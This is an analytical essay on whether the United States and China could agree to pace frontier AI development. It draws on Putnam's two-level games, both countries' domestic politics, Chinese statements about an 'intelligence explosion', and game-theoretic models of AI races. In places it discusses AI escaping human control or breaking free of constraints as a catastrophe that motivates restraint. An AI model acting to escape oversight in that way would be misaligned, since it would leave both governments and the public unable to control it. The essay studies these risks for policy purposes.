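In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) described international bargaining as a two-level game. A leader negotiates with foreign counterparts at one table and with legislators, agencies, interest groups and advisers at another. A leader's "win-set", in Putnam's terms, is all the agreements that the people at home would approve. Two leaders can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

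Suppose the United States and China are negotiating how long a company must wait before using a powerful new model to build the next one. Trump's supporters would accept at most four months. Xi's would insist on at least two, because Chinese companies want time to catch up. Both sides could then accept any wait between two and four months. If the Senate made clear that it would accept no more than three, the range would shrink, and the result would probably be closer to what the Americans wanted. Domestic limits can therefore help a leader negotiate. During the talks over the Panama Canal in the 1970s, the American secretary of state warned Panama that the treaty had to satisfy "at least sixty-seven senators". But if the Senate would accept no more than one month, no deal would be possible.

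Putnam also distinguishes a leader who chooses to break a promise from one who cannot keep it because people at home refuse. He calls the second case involuntary defection. A president might sincerely promise Xi that no American laboratory would train a certain kind of model, then find that Congress would not give the government the power to stop a laboratory from doing so. China would have trouble telling this apart from cheating, particularly because a president who was cheating could also blame Congress.

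Putnam's main example, the 1978 Bonn summit, is encouraging. West Germany promised to spend more, Japan to make new efforts to grow faster, and the United States to free its domestic oil prices. The governments kept nearly all of these promises. In each government, a powerful minority had already wanted the policy for domestic reasons and used foreign pressure to win the argument. American officials even invited the other governments to press them harder. An AI agreement would probably need a similar minority in each capital that already wants limits and would be glad to tell its opponents that the other government insists on them.

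### The administration's stake in the lead

The Trump administration has tied its foreign policy and its economic record to American leadership in AI. The strategic reasoning, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described it, is that American economic and military dominance would "evaporate" if China gained a decisive advantage. Truthdig's *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), a hostile account of the same reasoning, argues that once officials define technological leadership as a matter of national security, they can oppose any slowdown as a danger to the country. Trump ruled out "brakes" two days after meeting Xi in September and said that the leading country does not open its technology to others (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026).

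The US government may also acquire a direct financial stake in AI companies. According to *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建* (Zhou 周, 2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has urged the leading companies to discuss placing about 5% of their shares in a vehicle the government would choose. The government would then own part of the companies it was supposed to restrain, and strict limits on them could reduce the value of its shares. Ownership might also give officials more influence over the companies, but the government could get that influence without owning shares by passing a law.

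Share prices already react to talk of restraint. Technology and chip stocks fell in September after Anthropic and OpenAI signaled that they wanted slower frontier development, according to *AI巨头集体踩“刹车”，但距离真正的RSI还很遥远* in the Chinese outlet TMTPost (钛媒体). Trump treats the stock market as a measure of his success, so an agreement that investors disliked would hurt him within hours. The benefit would be avoiding a disaster, and voters rarely give leaders credit for that.

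The administration accepts some rules, at least when companies agree to them. On 29 September the White House announced a voluntary safety agreement, the Frontier Responsibility Joint Commitment, with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Policy Analyst Attacks America's New 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). On the same day Trump signed an order that gave regulators 60 days to define "super intelligence" in law, as part of an attempt to replace a patchwork of state rules with federal oversight. Many AI companies have long wanted relief from state rules, and they might accept a federal limit more readily if a president offered them a single national rulebook in exchange.

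### When companies ask for limits

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic went further in September by saying the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. *Trump downplays AI curbs as US races China for tech lead* (2026) reports that Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly backed this view. In November, Amodei proposed a law for frontier laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators, and the government could block dangerous training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before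 using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposes a general pause.

On 30 November, Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman made a different proposal, under which laboratories would agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), their suggested measure is perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. Within days, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected its use to push companies towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions and could make it more capable without lowering its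 perplexity much.

Amodei's proposal would require a wait between one generation and the next, so it directly addresses recursive self-improvement. But if generations became much more powerful, a fixed wait of 60 or 90 days might be too short to study one. OpenAI's proposal would instead limit ability, however quickly a company reaches it. This requires a reliable measure of ability, and the two companies already disagree about the first candidate.

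David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). He had made the same accusation against Anthropic in October 2025. Regulatory capture means that an industry shapes rules for its own benefit instead of the public's. A large company can pay for lawyers and evaluators and withstand a three-month wait, while a new competitor may run out of money. Chinese scholars have noticed a similar advantage. Tsinghua CISS, an international security center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, observes that American talk of existential risk from frontier models makes the technology giants both the source of danger and essential partners in controlling it.

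The accusation is plausible for some parts of the plan. Compulsory tests favor companies that already employ people to run them, and evaluators trained at one laboratory may come to think its methods are the correct ones. However, a wait before using a much stronger model hurts the company that has it, since competitors can use the time to catch up. Investors evidently did not expect a slowdown to make the industry richer. Sacks is also a venture capitalist, and investors in young technology companies have their own reasons to prefer light rules.

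A self-interested company could sincerely want the government to restrain every AI company, including itself. Each company spends heavily because it fears that the others will overtake it, and would save money if they all had to slow down. An agreement among themselves might break American competition law, so they have a good reason to ask the government to impose one. Their motives matter less if the rule is strict on the companies that propose it. Congress could exempt small developers whose models are far from the frontier, and choose evaluators who have no ties to the companies. If Amodei and Altman still supported the law after those changes, Sacks's accusation would be much less convincing.

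Brockman's record gives skeptics more reason for doubt. In 2025 he helped fund Leading the Future, a campaign group that started with more than $100 million and supported candidates who favored light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026. The 30 November proposal may mean that OpenAI's leaders have changed their minds, or that they expect regulation after the election and want to influence it. Either way, they would now find it awkward to tell Congress that limits are unthinkable.

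### Voters and the November midterms

Well before the incidents of 2026, Americans told pollsters that they wanted rules for AI. In a Gallup survey in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI development. In a YouGov poll that June, 43% were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. But people who worry about AI may still vote based on other issues, such as the price of electricity.

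Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in the November midterms. Candidates in both parties talked about AI, mainly job losses, utility bills that voters blamed on data centers, and children's use of chatbots, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026). Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But the industry's campaign groups did poorly, and groups that favored safety rules did well. Those results may influence members of Congress more than any poll, because they suggest that members can probably survive opposition from the AI industry.

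Voters' concerns about AI do not necessarily give leaders in Washington a mandate for an agreement with China. A voter who wants fewer data centers nearby might support a halt to frontier training, but might equally want existing AI kept away from children and care little about superintelligence. Strong legislation has become much more likely, in Transformer's judgment, but it still needs either Trump's signature or two thirds of both houses to override his veto.

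### Sixty-seven senators

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, which is 67 if all 100 take part, so 34 can block it. A party with 55 seats would need 12 votes from the other side even if all its own members voted yes. Senators also cannot change the terms alone, because China would have to agree.

The Kyoto Protocol shows how senators can defeat a treaty without voting on it. In July 1997 they resolved by 95 votes to 0 that the United States should not sign a climate agreement that bound rich countries without also requiring developing countries, such as China, to limit their emissions. Bill Clinton's government signed the protocol anyway but never submitted it for ratification. Senators would very likely demand that any AI agreement limiting American companies also place an equal, verifiable limit on Chinese companies.

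A president with a reputation for toughness may find it easier to win support at home for an agreement with a rival. Richard Nixon could visit Communist China in 1972 because few Americans suspected him of being soft on communism. *The Ratification Premium* accepts this but argues that presidents with a reputation for seeking peace can still win support by making deals with other powerful politicians at home. They have to make concessions for support that a hawk might get without any. Trump may be in Nixon's position on AI. Many Republican senators would oppose a Democratic president's agreement with Xi, and some of them would vote for the same text if Trump had signed it. Democrats who want AI limits would then have to decide whether they could vote for an agreement that would count as a success for him.

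A president can avoid the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs, as Barack Obama did when he joined the Paris climate agreement. Trump withdrew, Joe Biden rejoined and Trump withdrew again, so a Chinese negotiator knows that such a promise may not outlast the president who makes it. Congress could also approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law, which needs a majority in both houses and usually 60 votes in the Senate to end debate. Trump can promise Xi that American companies will wait, but he may need a law that gives him new authority to make them do it.

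The most practical course might be a political commitment between the two presidents, backed by an American law that restrains American AI companies for as long as China restrains its own. A later president could abandon the commitment but would need Congress to repeal the law. Senators have shown they will vote against the industry's wishes. In July 2025 they voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill, although protecting children and states' rights was easier to defend than an agreement with Beijing would be.

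### What the Communist Party wants from AI

The Communist Party has long tried to control technologies that help people organize or spread ideas. Since August 2023, AI services for the Chinese public have had to uphold "core socialist values", and many providers must submit to a security assessment and register their algorithms. Chinese officials therefore already have routine power to keep a model off the market, and American officials would need a new law to get the same power. Chinese officials mainly use it to police political speech, which requires different tests from those that check whether people could lose control of a model.

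An AI that escaped human control would also escape the Party's control, and it could threaten the Party's monopoly on power long before it threatened humanity. This gives Xi a selfish reason to fear such an AI that an elected president doesn't have. His interest in keeping that monopoly also makes obedient AI very attractive to him, because it could watch the population, censor the internet and command weapons without sympathizing with protesters. The Party can therefore want AI to be both strictly controlled and as powerful as possible.

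China also wants to catch up with the United States. In 2017 its government set the goal of becoming the world's leading center of AI innovation by 2030. Zhou thinks the gap is narrowing, which makes a freeze at today's levels even less attractive to Xi. Foreign customers give the government another reason to keep developing AI. In *全球亟须加快完善人工智能治理体系*, a report for the state news agency Xinhua, Zhang (张, 2026) describes Chinese open models as a common good for poorer countries and says that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in weekly use on one large international platform. China would lose some of that influence under a ban on publishing model weights.

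The Chinese public gives the Party little reason to slow AI development. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents thought that AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39% of Americans. That may change if AI takes jobs from graduates, whose unemployment already worries the Party. But slowing AI development to protect those jobs would not affect dangerous research at the best laboratories.

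China's progress towards a general AI law has been uneven. The State Council, China's cabinet, included one in its legislative plans for 2023 and 2024, then dropped it in favor of narrower rules. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 mention AI risks and safety. On 3 November the economic planning agency promised to speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to ifeng's *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). Standards that covered training as well as release could serve as China's part of an agreement, but nothing the agency announced would limit how capable a model can be.

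### An intelligence explosion in the Party's journal

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") published Qing Yuan's essay on the global governance of AI, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (青原, 2026). The essay lists dangers that cross borders, including faked recordings of politicians, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and weapons that speed up a conflict through misjudgment. Qing Yuan finds it even more alarming that frontier models already show signs of breaking free of human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", Qing Yuan writes, AI might develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival.

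Qing Yuan then writes that such risks spread quickly across borders and that no country can manage them alone. This matters as much for an agreement, because it comes close to the first premise of the argument from self-interest, that an escaped AI would not spare the country that built it.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the *Qiushi* essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to jacquesthibs. The Central Committee publishes *Qiushi*, and officials read it to learn which ideas and phrases the leadership approves. After such an essay, an official who mentions human extinction in a meeting is less likely to sound like they are repeating American propaganda.

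But jacquesthibs also notes that the essay doesn't call for slowing down, and that some may read it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Some Chinese readers take the key term, *zhineng baofa* (translated as "intelligence explosion"), to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence, which need not involve AI that improves itself.

Qing Yuan's recommendations support the cautious reading. In the essay, Qing Yuan asks for safety red lines, early warning and lasting human control, close to what Xi has said for years. Qing Yuan also wants room for industry to experiment, and compares AI to a legendary swift horse that people should ride well. The essay includes an attack on unnamed countries for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs. Since full agreement is not possible soon, Qing Yuan proposes starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health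 and disaster relief. Cooperation on flood warnings might build trust, but it would do nothing to stop an intelligence explosion in the meantime.

*人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter article published on *Qiushi*'s website (求是网) on 27 November, repeats the passage on human survival. The editors had eleven days to notice any displeasure from the leadership and kept the words, so the warning was not a slip. This is good evidence that the leadership tolerates the idea, but much weaker evidence that it has adopted it. Evidence of a change in policy would be far stronger if Xi used the phrase himself or if it appeared in a draft AI law.

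Other Chinese views of AI vary. State media had already reported the September warnings by Anthropic researchers, as a translation by Cowhig (2026) shows in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. But Beijing dismissed some warnings as "fearmongering" meant to hold China back, according to *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026). The scholar Jiang Yuhao doubts AI's economic importance, arguing in an article described by ChinaTechNews that huge spending on AI has not made most industries more productive. An official who agreed with Jiang would expect neither great danger nor great benefit from AI.

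### How Chinese companies talk about self-improving AI

Chinese companies discuss self-improving AI openly, mostly as a goal. In September Tang Jie, a founder of Zhipu (also called Z.ai), wrote that the company was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed. According to *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (ifeng, 凤凰网, 2026), a Zhipu model spent two weeks improving the software that runs it and roughly tripled its throughput. Humans still set the goals and reviewed every risky change.

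Zhipu had just raised 33.5 billion yuan, nearly $5 billion, and set aside 60% of it for recursive self-improvement. It plans for each model to help produce training data, practice tasks and computing systems for the next. The company also signed the 2024 Seoul promise on intolerable risks. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that Tang sees self-improvement as a critical path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities, but also thinks it creates new risks for human oversight.

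Others sound calmer. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea" (reported by jacquesthibs) and sees AI competition as a "long-term game" (Deng, 2026, *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’*). Researchers from leading Chinese universities and technology companies have published a five-stage plan (CNA, 2026, *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*) under the title "The Last AI Built by Humans", which would probably introduce a warning in an American essay.

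Parekh (2026), in *AI: The AI Existential Risk Essays, US vs China*, looked for Chinese equivalents of the long essays on AI risk that heads of American AI labs write, and found none. Jacquesthibs suspects that Chinese companies have come to believe that AI could match people, but not yet that it could far surpass them. Politics may also explain the absence, since Chinese executives who remember what happened to Jack Ma have good reason not to tell the public that the government has overlooked a mortal danger.

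Zhipu's plans also show where the Party's interests conflict. Qing Yuan warns of AI that evolves by itself, and Zhipu is spending most of its new money on developing such AI. But the company runs its models on more than 100,000 Chinese-made chips, which suits a government that wants to depend less on America. So far officials have let the company continue.

### Who could move Trump

Bessent is the person most likely to persuade Trump to sign. He has spoken in favor of cooperation on testing, and Trump trusts him on trade. If Amodei and Altman told Trump privately what they have written publicly, Bessent could argue that the leading companies had consented. Republicans who distrust large technology companies could defend a limit to voters as protection from Silicon Valley, and Democrats could supply many of the votes in Congress. The company leaders and Bessent are Washington's closest equivalent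 to Putnam's minority of 1978, and they might even find it useful if Xi pressed harder for limits.

Sacks and Kratsios could persuade Trump to withdraw, especially if Nvidia and other companies that profit from rapid growth supported them. A sharp fall in share prices might lead him to withdraw even without their urging. The most dangerous opposition in the Senate would form if Trump appeared to have traded advanced chips or a concession over Taiwan for the agreement. Republican hawks and Democrats could then vote against it together, and they would need only 34 votes to block it. If credible evidence emerged that China was cheating, hardly anyone would defend the deal.

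### Who could move Xi

Xi needs no comparable vote. The Standing Committee of China's legislature ratifies important treaties, but it approves what the Party leadership has already decided. Putnam points out that approval at home need not be democratic, and gives the example of Japan's armed forces, which had a special role in ratifying a naval treaty in 1930. China's generals are in a weaker position than Japan's were. In January 2026, after years of purges, Xi's government put the country's most senior general, Zhang Youxia, under investigation.

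The people best placed to persuade Xi are those he already listens to on threats to the Party. Security officials could argue that a self-improving model might become too powerful for the Party to control. Scientists could give them evidence, and some Chinese experts know their American counterparts well through the 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security that Tsinghua CISS and Brookings have held since 2019. Smith (2026) argues in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that Americans who want restraint need to make China properly scared. A demonstration of the danger by Chinese researchers on a Chinese model would probably do more to achieve this than further essays by Americans.

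Xi would be most likely to withdraw if he concluded that the agreement was keeping China behind. More chip restrictions like those of November would strengthen that suspicion. Economic planners with growth targets and generals who want autonomous weapons could then tell him that the Americans had never meant to treat China as an equal. The Party holds its next congress in the autumn of 2027, when Xi may seek a fourth term as its leader, and he will not want to have accepted permanent second place by then. He could also withdraw without announcing it. China's legislature would not demand an explanation, and the Americans might learn of his decision only from what they saw at the data centers.

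## When racing pays and when restraint pays

Even if Trump and Xi could win over everyone at home, each would still have to decide whether he wanted a deal. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can answer that for any given guess about the stakes and the danger. The simplest useful game treats each country as one person and leaves out most of the world, but it still shows why two selfish states might have to race at one level of danger and prefer to stop at another.

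### A game with two states

Each state chooses to race towards superintelligence or to hold back, without seeing the other's choice. Each counts only its own gains and losses, and three things can happen to it:

- It wins the race and keeps control of its AI, a gain of W.
- Its rival wins and keeps control, a loss of L.
- Somebody's AI escapes control, a loss of D for both states.

The chance of catastrophe is p if one state races and q if both do. Normally q is larger than p, because competitors hurry and either of two projects can go wrong.

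If both states hold back, nothing changes and each gets 0. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, so on average it gets (1−p)W − pD, while its rival gets −(1−p)L − pD. If both race, each has an even chance of winning if there is no catastrophe, and on average each gets (1−q)(W−L)/2 − qD.

Let W be 10, L be 20 and D be 90. The harm from losing is then twice the gain from winning, and the harm from a catastrophe is nine times that gain. These numbers are invented, and only their ratios matter. The table shows one state's average result at three levels of danger.

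| | p = 5%, q = 8% | p = 20%, q = 30% | p = 20%, q = 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Only its rival races | −23.5 | −34 | −34 |
| Both race | −11.8 | −30.5 | −39 |
| Best choice if the rival holds back | Race | Hold back | Hold back |
| Best choice if the rival races | Race | Race | Hold back |

When the danger is 5% or 8%, a state whose rival holds back gets 5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If its rival races, it gets −11.8 by racing and −23.5 by holding back. Racing is better either way, so both race and get −11.8, although each would have got 0 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Somebody has to change the payoffs to solve it, because a state that expects its rival to keep a promise to hold back still gains 5 by breaking its own.

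At 20% and 30%, a state whose rival holds back now does better by holding back too, with 0 against −10 for racing. If both hold back, neither has a reason to start racing. But if its rival races, a state does slightly better by racing too, with −30.5 against −34. This is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's hunters, who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. A hunter who suspects that another will leave to chase a hare does better to chase one himself. Similarly, each state needs only assurance that its rival will hold back to prefer holding back itself.

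The heads of two leading AI companies have described their own position in almost these terms. When an interviewer asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause that all his competitors were certain to join, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. Both men were speaking about companies, so their answers don't show what a president would do.

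At 20% and 40%, a state does best to hold back whatever its rival does. A second racer adds so much danger that even a state certain to be defeated if the world survives does better to stay out. An agreement would then be almost unnecessary, since each state would stop for its own sake.

### How much danger is enough

A government expects to gain from racing alone if (1−p)W is greater than pD, where p is the probability that racing ends in disaster, W is the gain from winning, and D is the loss from disaster. This holds when p is below W/(W+D), which is 10% if W is 10 and D is 90. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when p is below this threshold, and mutual restraint can hold when p is above it.

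*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* uses nearly the same game and reaches the same threshold. The post quotes and disputes a claim by the commentator Hunter Ash that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%. Ash would be right only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good. If a catastrophe is 99 times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 1%.

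L does not appear in the formula. The post is therefore correct that fear of being beaten can never turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma. But the fear still makes cooperation harder, because it raises how much trust a stag hunt requires.

Suppose a leader thinks the rival will hold back with probability r. When p is 20% and q is 30%, holding back gives −34(1−r) on average, and racing gives −10r − 30.5(1−r). Holding back is better once r exceeds about 26%. If defeat were twice as bad, with L at 40, the leader would have to be 56% sure that the rival would hold back. Just above the threshold, where p is 11% and q is 15%, a leader with the original L of 20 would have to be 91% sure, because racing against a rival who holds back would do the leader almost no harm, while holding back against a rival who races would do a great deal.

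Katzke and Futerman, who call the situation a trust dilemma, are therefore right that moderate confidence in a rival's restraint can be enough, but only if leaders think the danger is well above the threshold. A government that thinks the danger is barely above it will want near certainty that its rival will hold back. This matters because a president who has only just accepted that there is a danger will probably think the risk is moderate rather than huge.

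### When an extra racer adds no danger

Unlike the table, the post assumes that doom is equally likely whether one side races or both do, on the grounds that the first superintelligence would prevent any other. If p and q are equal, racing is always the best response to a rival that races, unless doom is certain. The other state cannot change the chance of catastrophe, so it has only victory and defeat to consider.

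This may help explain the much gloomier result in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), where the players race however large the shared catastrophe is. The game above gives that result only when a state is sure that its rival will race and thinks its own project will add nothing to the danger. An official who says "China will build it anyway" is usually assuming both.

The second assumption is easier to attack. Suppose both projects would be finished and each had an independent 20% chance of escaping control. The chance that at least one escaped would be 36%. With the payoffs used here, holding back is the best response to a racing rival once q passes about 34%, so 36% would be just enough. If defeat were twice as bad, q would have to pass 47%, and the state would race after all. Whether a rival's lead is a reason to hurry or to stop therefore depends partly on the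 technical question of whether the first superintelligence would prevent a second.

### Two leaders with different beliefs

Suppose instead that the leaders disagree about the danger. One believes that p is 20% and q is 30%, while the other, a skeptic, believes they are 5% and 8%. The skeptic races whatever the other does. The worried leader can see this and races too, because racing then yields −30.5 and restraint yields −34. Both countries end up racing despite the worried leader's fear, and that leader thinks the race has a 30% chance of ending in catastrophe.

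A more frightened leader, who put q at 40%, would stay out of the race. But the skeptic would still race alone, and the frightened leader would still estimate a 20% chance of disaster. Stopping the race requires convincing both leaders, because convincing one can stop only that country's project.

Both leaders may race even if neither is a skeptic. Suppose both privately believe the 20% and 30% figures, but each sees only a 20% chance that the other will hold back. Both will race, because each needed that chance to be 26%. Each will then take the other's project as proof of having been right. A president who publicly calls the danger a hoax, as Trump did in September, makes this mistake more likely in Beijing, even if he later changes his mind in private. Before a limit can work, each leader has to believe in the danger, know that the other believes in it, and know that the other knows. Economists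 call this common knowledge. In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) expect countries to keep accelerating until there are ways to coordinate based on common knowledge.

### The security dilemma

Political scientists worried about this kind of trap long before AI. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe, so they respond, and all of them end up more exposed even if none wanted to attack. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, used the prisoner's dilemma to work out when states escape it. Cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting others gains little, mutual hostility does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. In the game above, these conditions correspond to a small L, a small W, a large qD and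 a high r.

Jervis added that the dilemma is milder under two conditions the game leaves out: when defense has the advantage over offense, and when other states can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. A fortress, for example, cannot be used to invade, so building one need not alarm a neighbor.

Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that finds flaws in a country's own software can find them in a rival's, and a data center looks the same from above whether it is training a medical system or a weapon. It is less clear whether AI favors defense. If defenders can use it to repair software faster than attackers can break in, being a few months behind is tolerable and L is small. If the first superintelligence could disarm everyone else, L is about as large as it can be, and even states with no hostile plans would find it hard to wait.

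### Why knowing more can make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known formal model of an AI race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of care from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its care, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's care is 0.7, there is a 70% chance of avoiding disaster. If disaster occurs, every team gets nothing.

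The model also includes a measure of enmity. At 0, a team is as happy to see a rival succeed safely as to succeed itself. At 1, it considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster. *Racing to the precipice* finds that more teams and more enmity both increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. It also finds, more surprisingly, that the danger rises as teams learn more about their own and one another's capabilities.

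The simplest case shows why. Suppose there are two teams with enmity at 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If neither team knows its own capability or its rival's, a team that cuts some care may well gain nothing, since it might have won or lost anyway. Both settle on a care level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. If both teams know both capabilities, the stronger team can take only as much care as its lead, because with any more it would lose. The average lead is one third, so the chance of disaster is 67%. Teams that know they are far ahead become more careful, but big leads are too rare to make up for the close races.

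Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) studied the same question for states in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They found that states may compete less if information reveals that they are far apart, but have a reason to cut corners if it reveals that they are close. They also found that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead greatly increases the chance of victory.

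These models cover only knowledge of how strong a rival is, so they don't show that secrecy in general is good for safety. In the stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on whether its rival is racing, and knowing more about that helps a state that wants to hold back. An inspector who could confirm that a laboratory was obeying a limit, without revealing how close it was to the next breakthrough, would give rivals only the helpful kind of information.

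Even news about conduct can backfire. *Racing to Ruin* models two companies that are advancing a dangerous technology and cannot restart once they stop. If each sees immediately when the other stops, both stop at a definite point. If the news travels too slowly, both may race until disaster is certain, because a company that stopped would fall behind long before its rival noticed and followed.

Fudenberg and Koh then let each company suspect that its rival is irrational and will never stop. In one of their examples, each thinks there is only about an 8% chance that the other is rational. If news that a company has stopped reaches its rival slowly, the two can still stop together on an agreed date. If the news travels faster, each would rather keep going until it sees the other stop, so the agreed date fails. Stopping first becomes worthwhile only when news travels about four times faster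 than that. A small increase in transparency can therefore make things worse, which is an argument for making transparency very good.

### Models in which catastrophe is worse than defeat

*Racing to the Precipice* assumes that nothing is worse than losing to a hated rival. Someone who believes that extinction is worse than defeat will think this tilts the model towards racing. Roussel and colleagues removed this assumption and let two states choose between racing, with a 15% risk that a winner loses control, and pausing to make their work as safe as possible. They found four possible outcomes, which they call worlds. Both states race in one world, and both pause in another. In the third, called trust, either can happen, as in a stag hunt. In the fourth, called subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

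Their formulas give thresholds for two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race. If the route to superintelligence is fairly certain, both race when a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in the world of trust, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. If the route is more uncertain, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a state that cuts corners is less sure of winning.

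Subversion appears when one state is ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both were equally careful, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses, and finds the risk worth taking. The leader still prefers to stay careful because it expects to win more often than not.

In this model, a lead tempts the other side to gamble, but American politicians tend to treat their country's lead as a reason not to need an agreement. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds, more reassuringly, that if the rivals are only moderately hostile or the laggard is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. So the laggard's willingness to gamble depends on how hostile the rivals are as well as on the size of the gap.

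In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that pauses can still win, slowly and safely. An agreement that really stopped all work on superintelligence would require the leading state to give up a likely victory, so that state would be much less keen to sign.

Abraham and colleagues at the American research organization RAND similarly assume that somebody will develop AGI, and that each country only chooses whether to be careful or hasty. In their model, coming first is worth A, coming second is worth B, and a careful country facing a hasty one comes first with probability x. If either is hasty, both lose c. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5−x)(A−B) is greater than c, and in a coordination game like the stag hunt if it is less than c.

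For example, let A be 100, B be 40 and x be 30%. A country that acts hastily against a careful rival gains 0.2 × 60 = 12, so cooperation can hold once the shared loss is above 12. A treaty that guaranteed the loser a good share of the benefits would raise B and lower that threshold.

### Races that take years

Real countries choose repeatedly and can watch each other, and a state that breaks a promise this year may be punished for it next year. Abraham and colleagues therefore also let their two countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. If both know exactly which round will be the last, cooperation breaks down. Neither can punish the other for haste in the last round, so both are hasty then. That removes the threat that kept them careful in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

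If the countries don't know when AGI will arrive, each can keep the other careful by threatening to be hasty forever after any breach. With the numbers above but a shared cost of 6, a single round would be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each year without AGI brings each country 2 if both are careful and 1 if both are hasty, and brings 4 to a country that is hasty while the other is careful. If the chance of AGI arriving in any year is 10%, both countries do better by staying careful. At 60%, each does better by cheating, because AGI will probably arrive before the other can retaliate.

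This is a problem for governments that hope to wait for clearer evidence, because the evidence will probably be clearest when superintelligence is close, and by then the threat of retaliation will have lost most of its deterrent effect. In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, however, Root (2026) includes existential risks that build up on the way to AGI and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation against the technology's spread.

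A single choice also leaves out speed. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that choose at every moment how fast to advance, while safety research improves at its own steady pace. A disaster that would end both companies becomes possible only once the most advanced AI exceeds what safety research can handle. The model is about profits, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

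The results match the three columns of the table above. When the risk of disaster is low, steady restraint cannot last. In a middle range, both racing and "pacing", which means advancing no faster than safety, are stable. When the risk is high, pacing is stable but endless racing is not. Suppose a company's profits grow at a rate of 2 with its own progress and shrink at a rate of 1 with its rival's, and safety advances at half of full speed. The middle range then covers disaster rates from 0.5 to 1. If safety advances at nine tenths of full speed, the range is 0.1 to 0.2, so pacing becomes worthwhile at a much lower risk.

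Better safety research strengthens the case for restraint, even though it also makes racing less dangerous, because a company that limits its development to the pace of safety research gives up very little when that research moves fast. For governments, this means that spending on safety research may also make a limit on development easier to accept.

In the same model, pacing may collapse in the middle range if a company can develop a system in secret for long enough to build a lead before its rival responds. This is why it matters that companies hold unreleased systems.

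### What the numbers leave out

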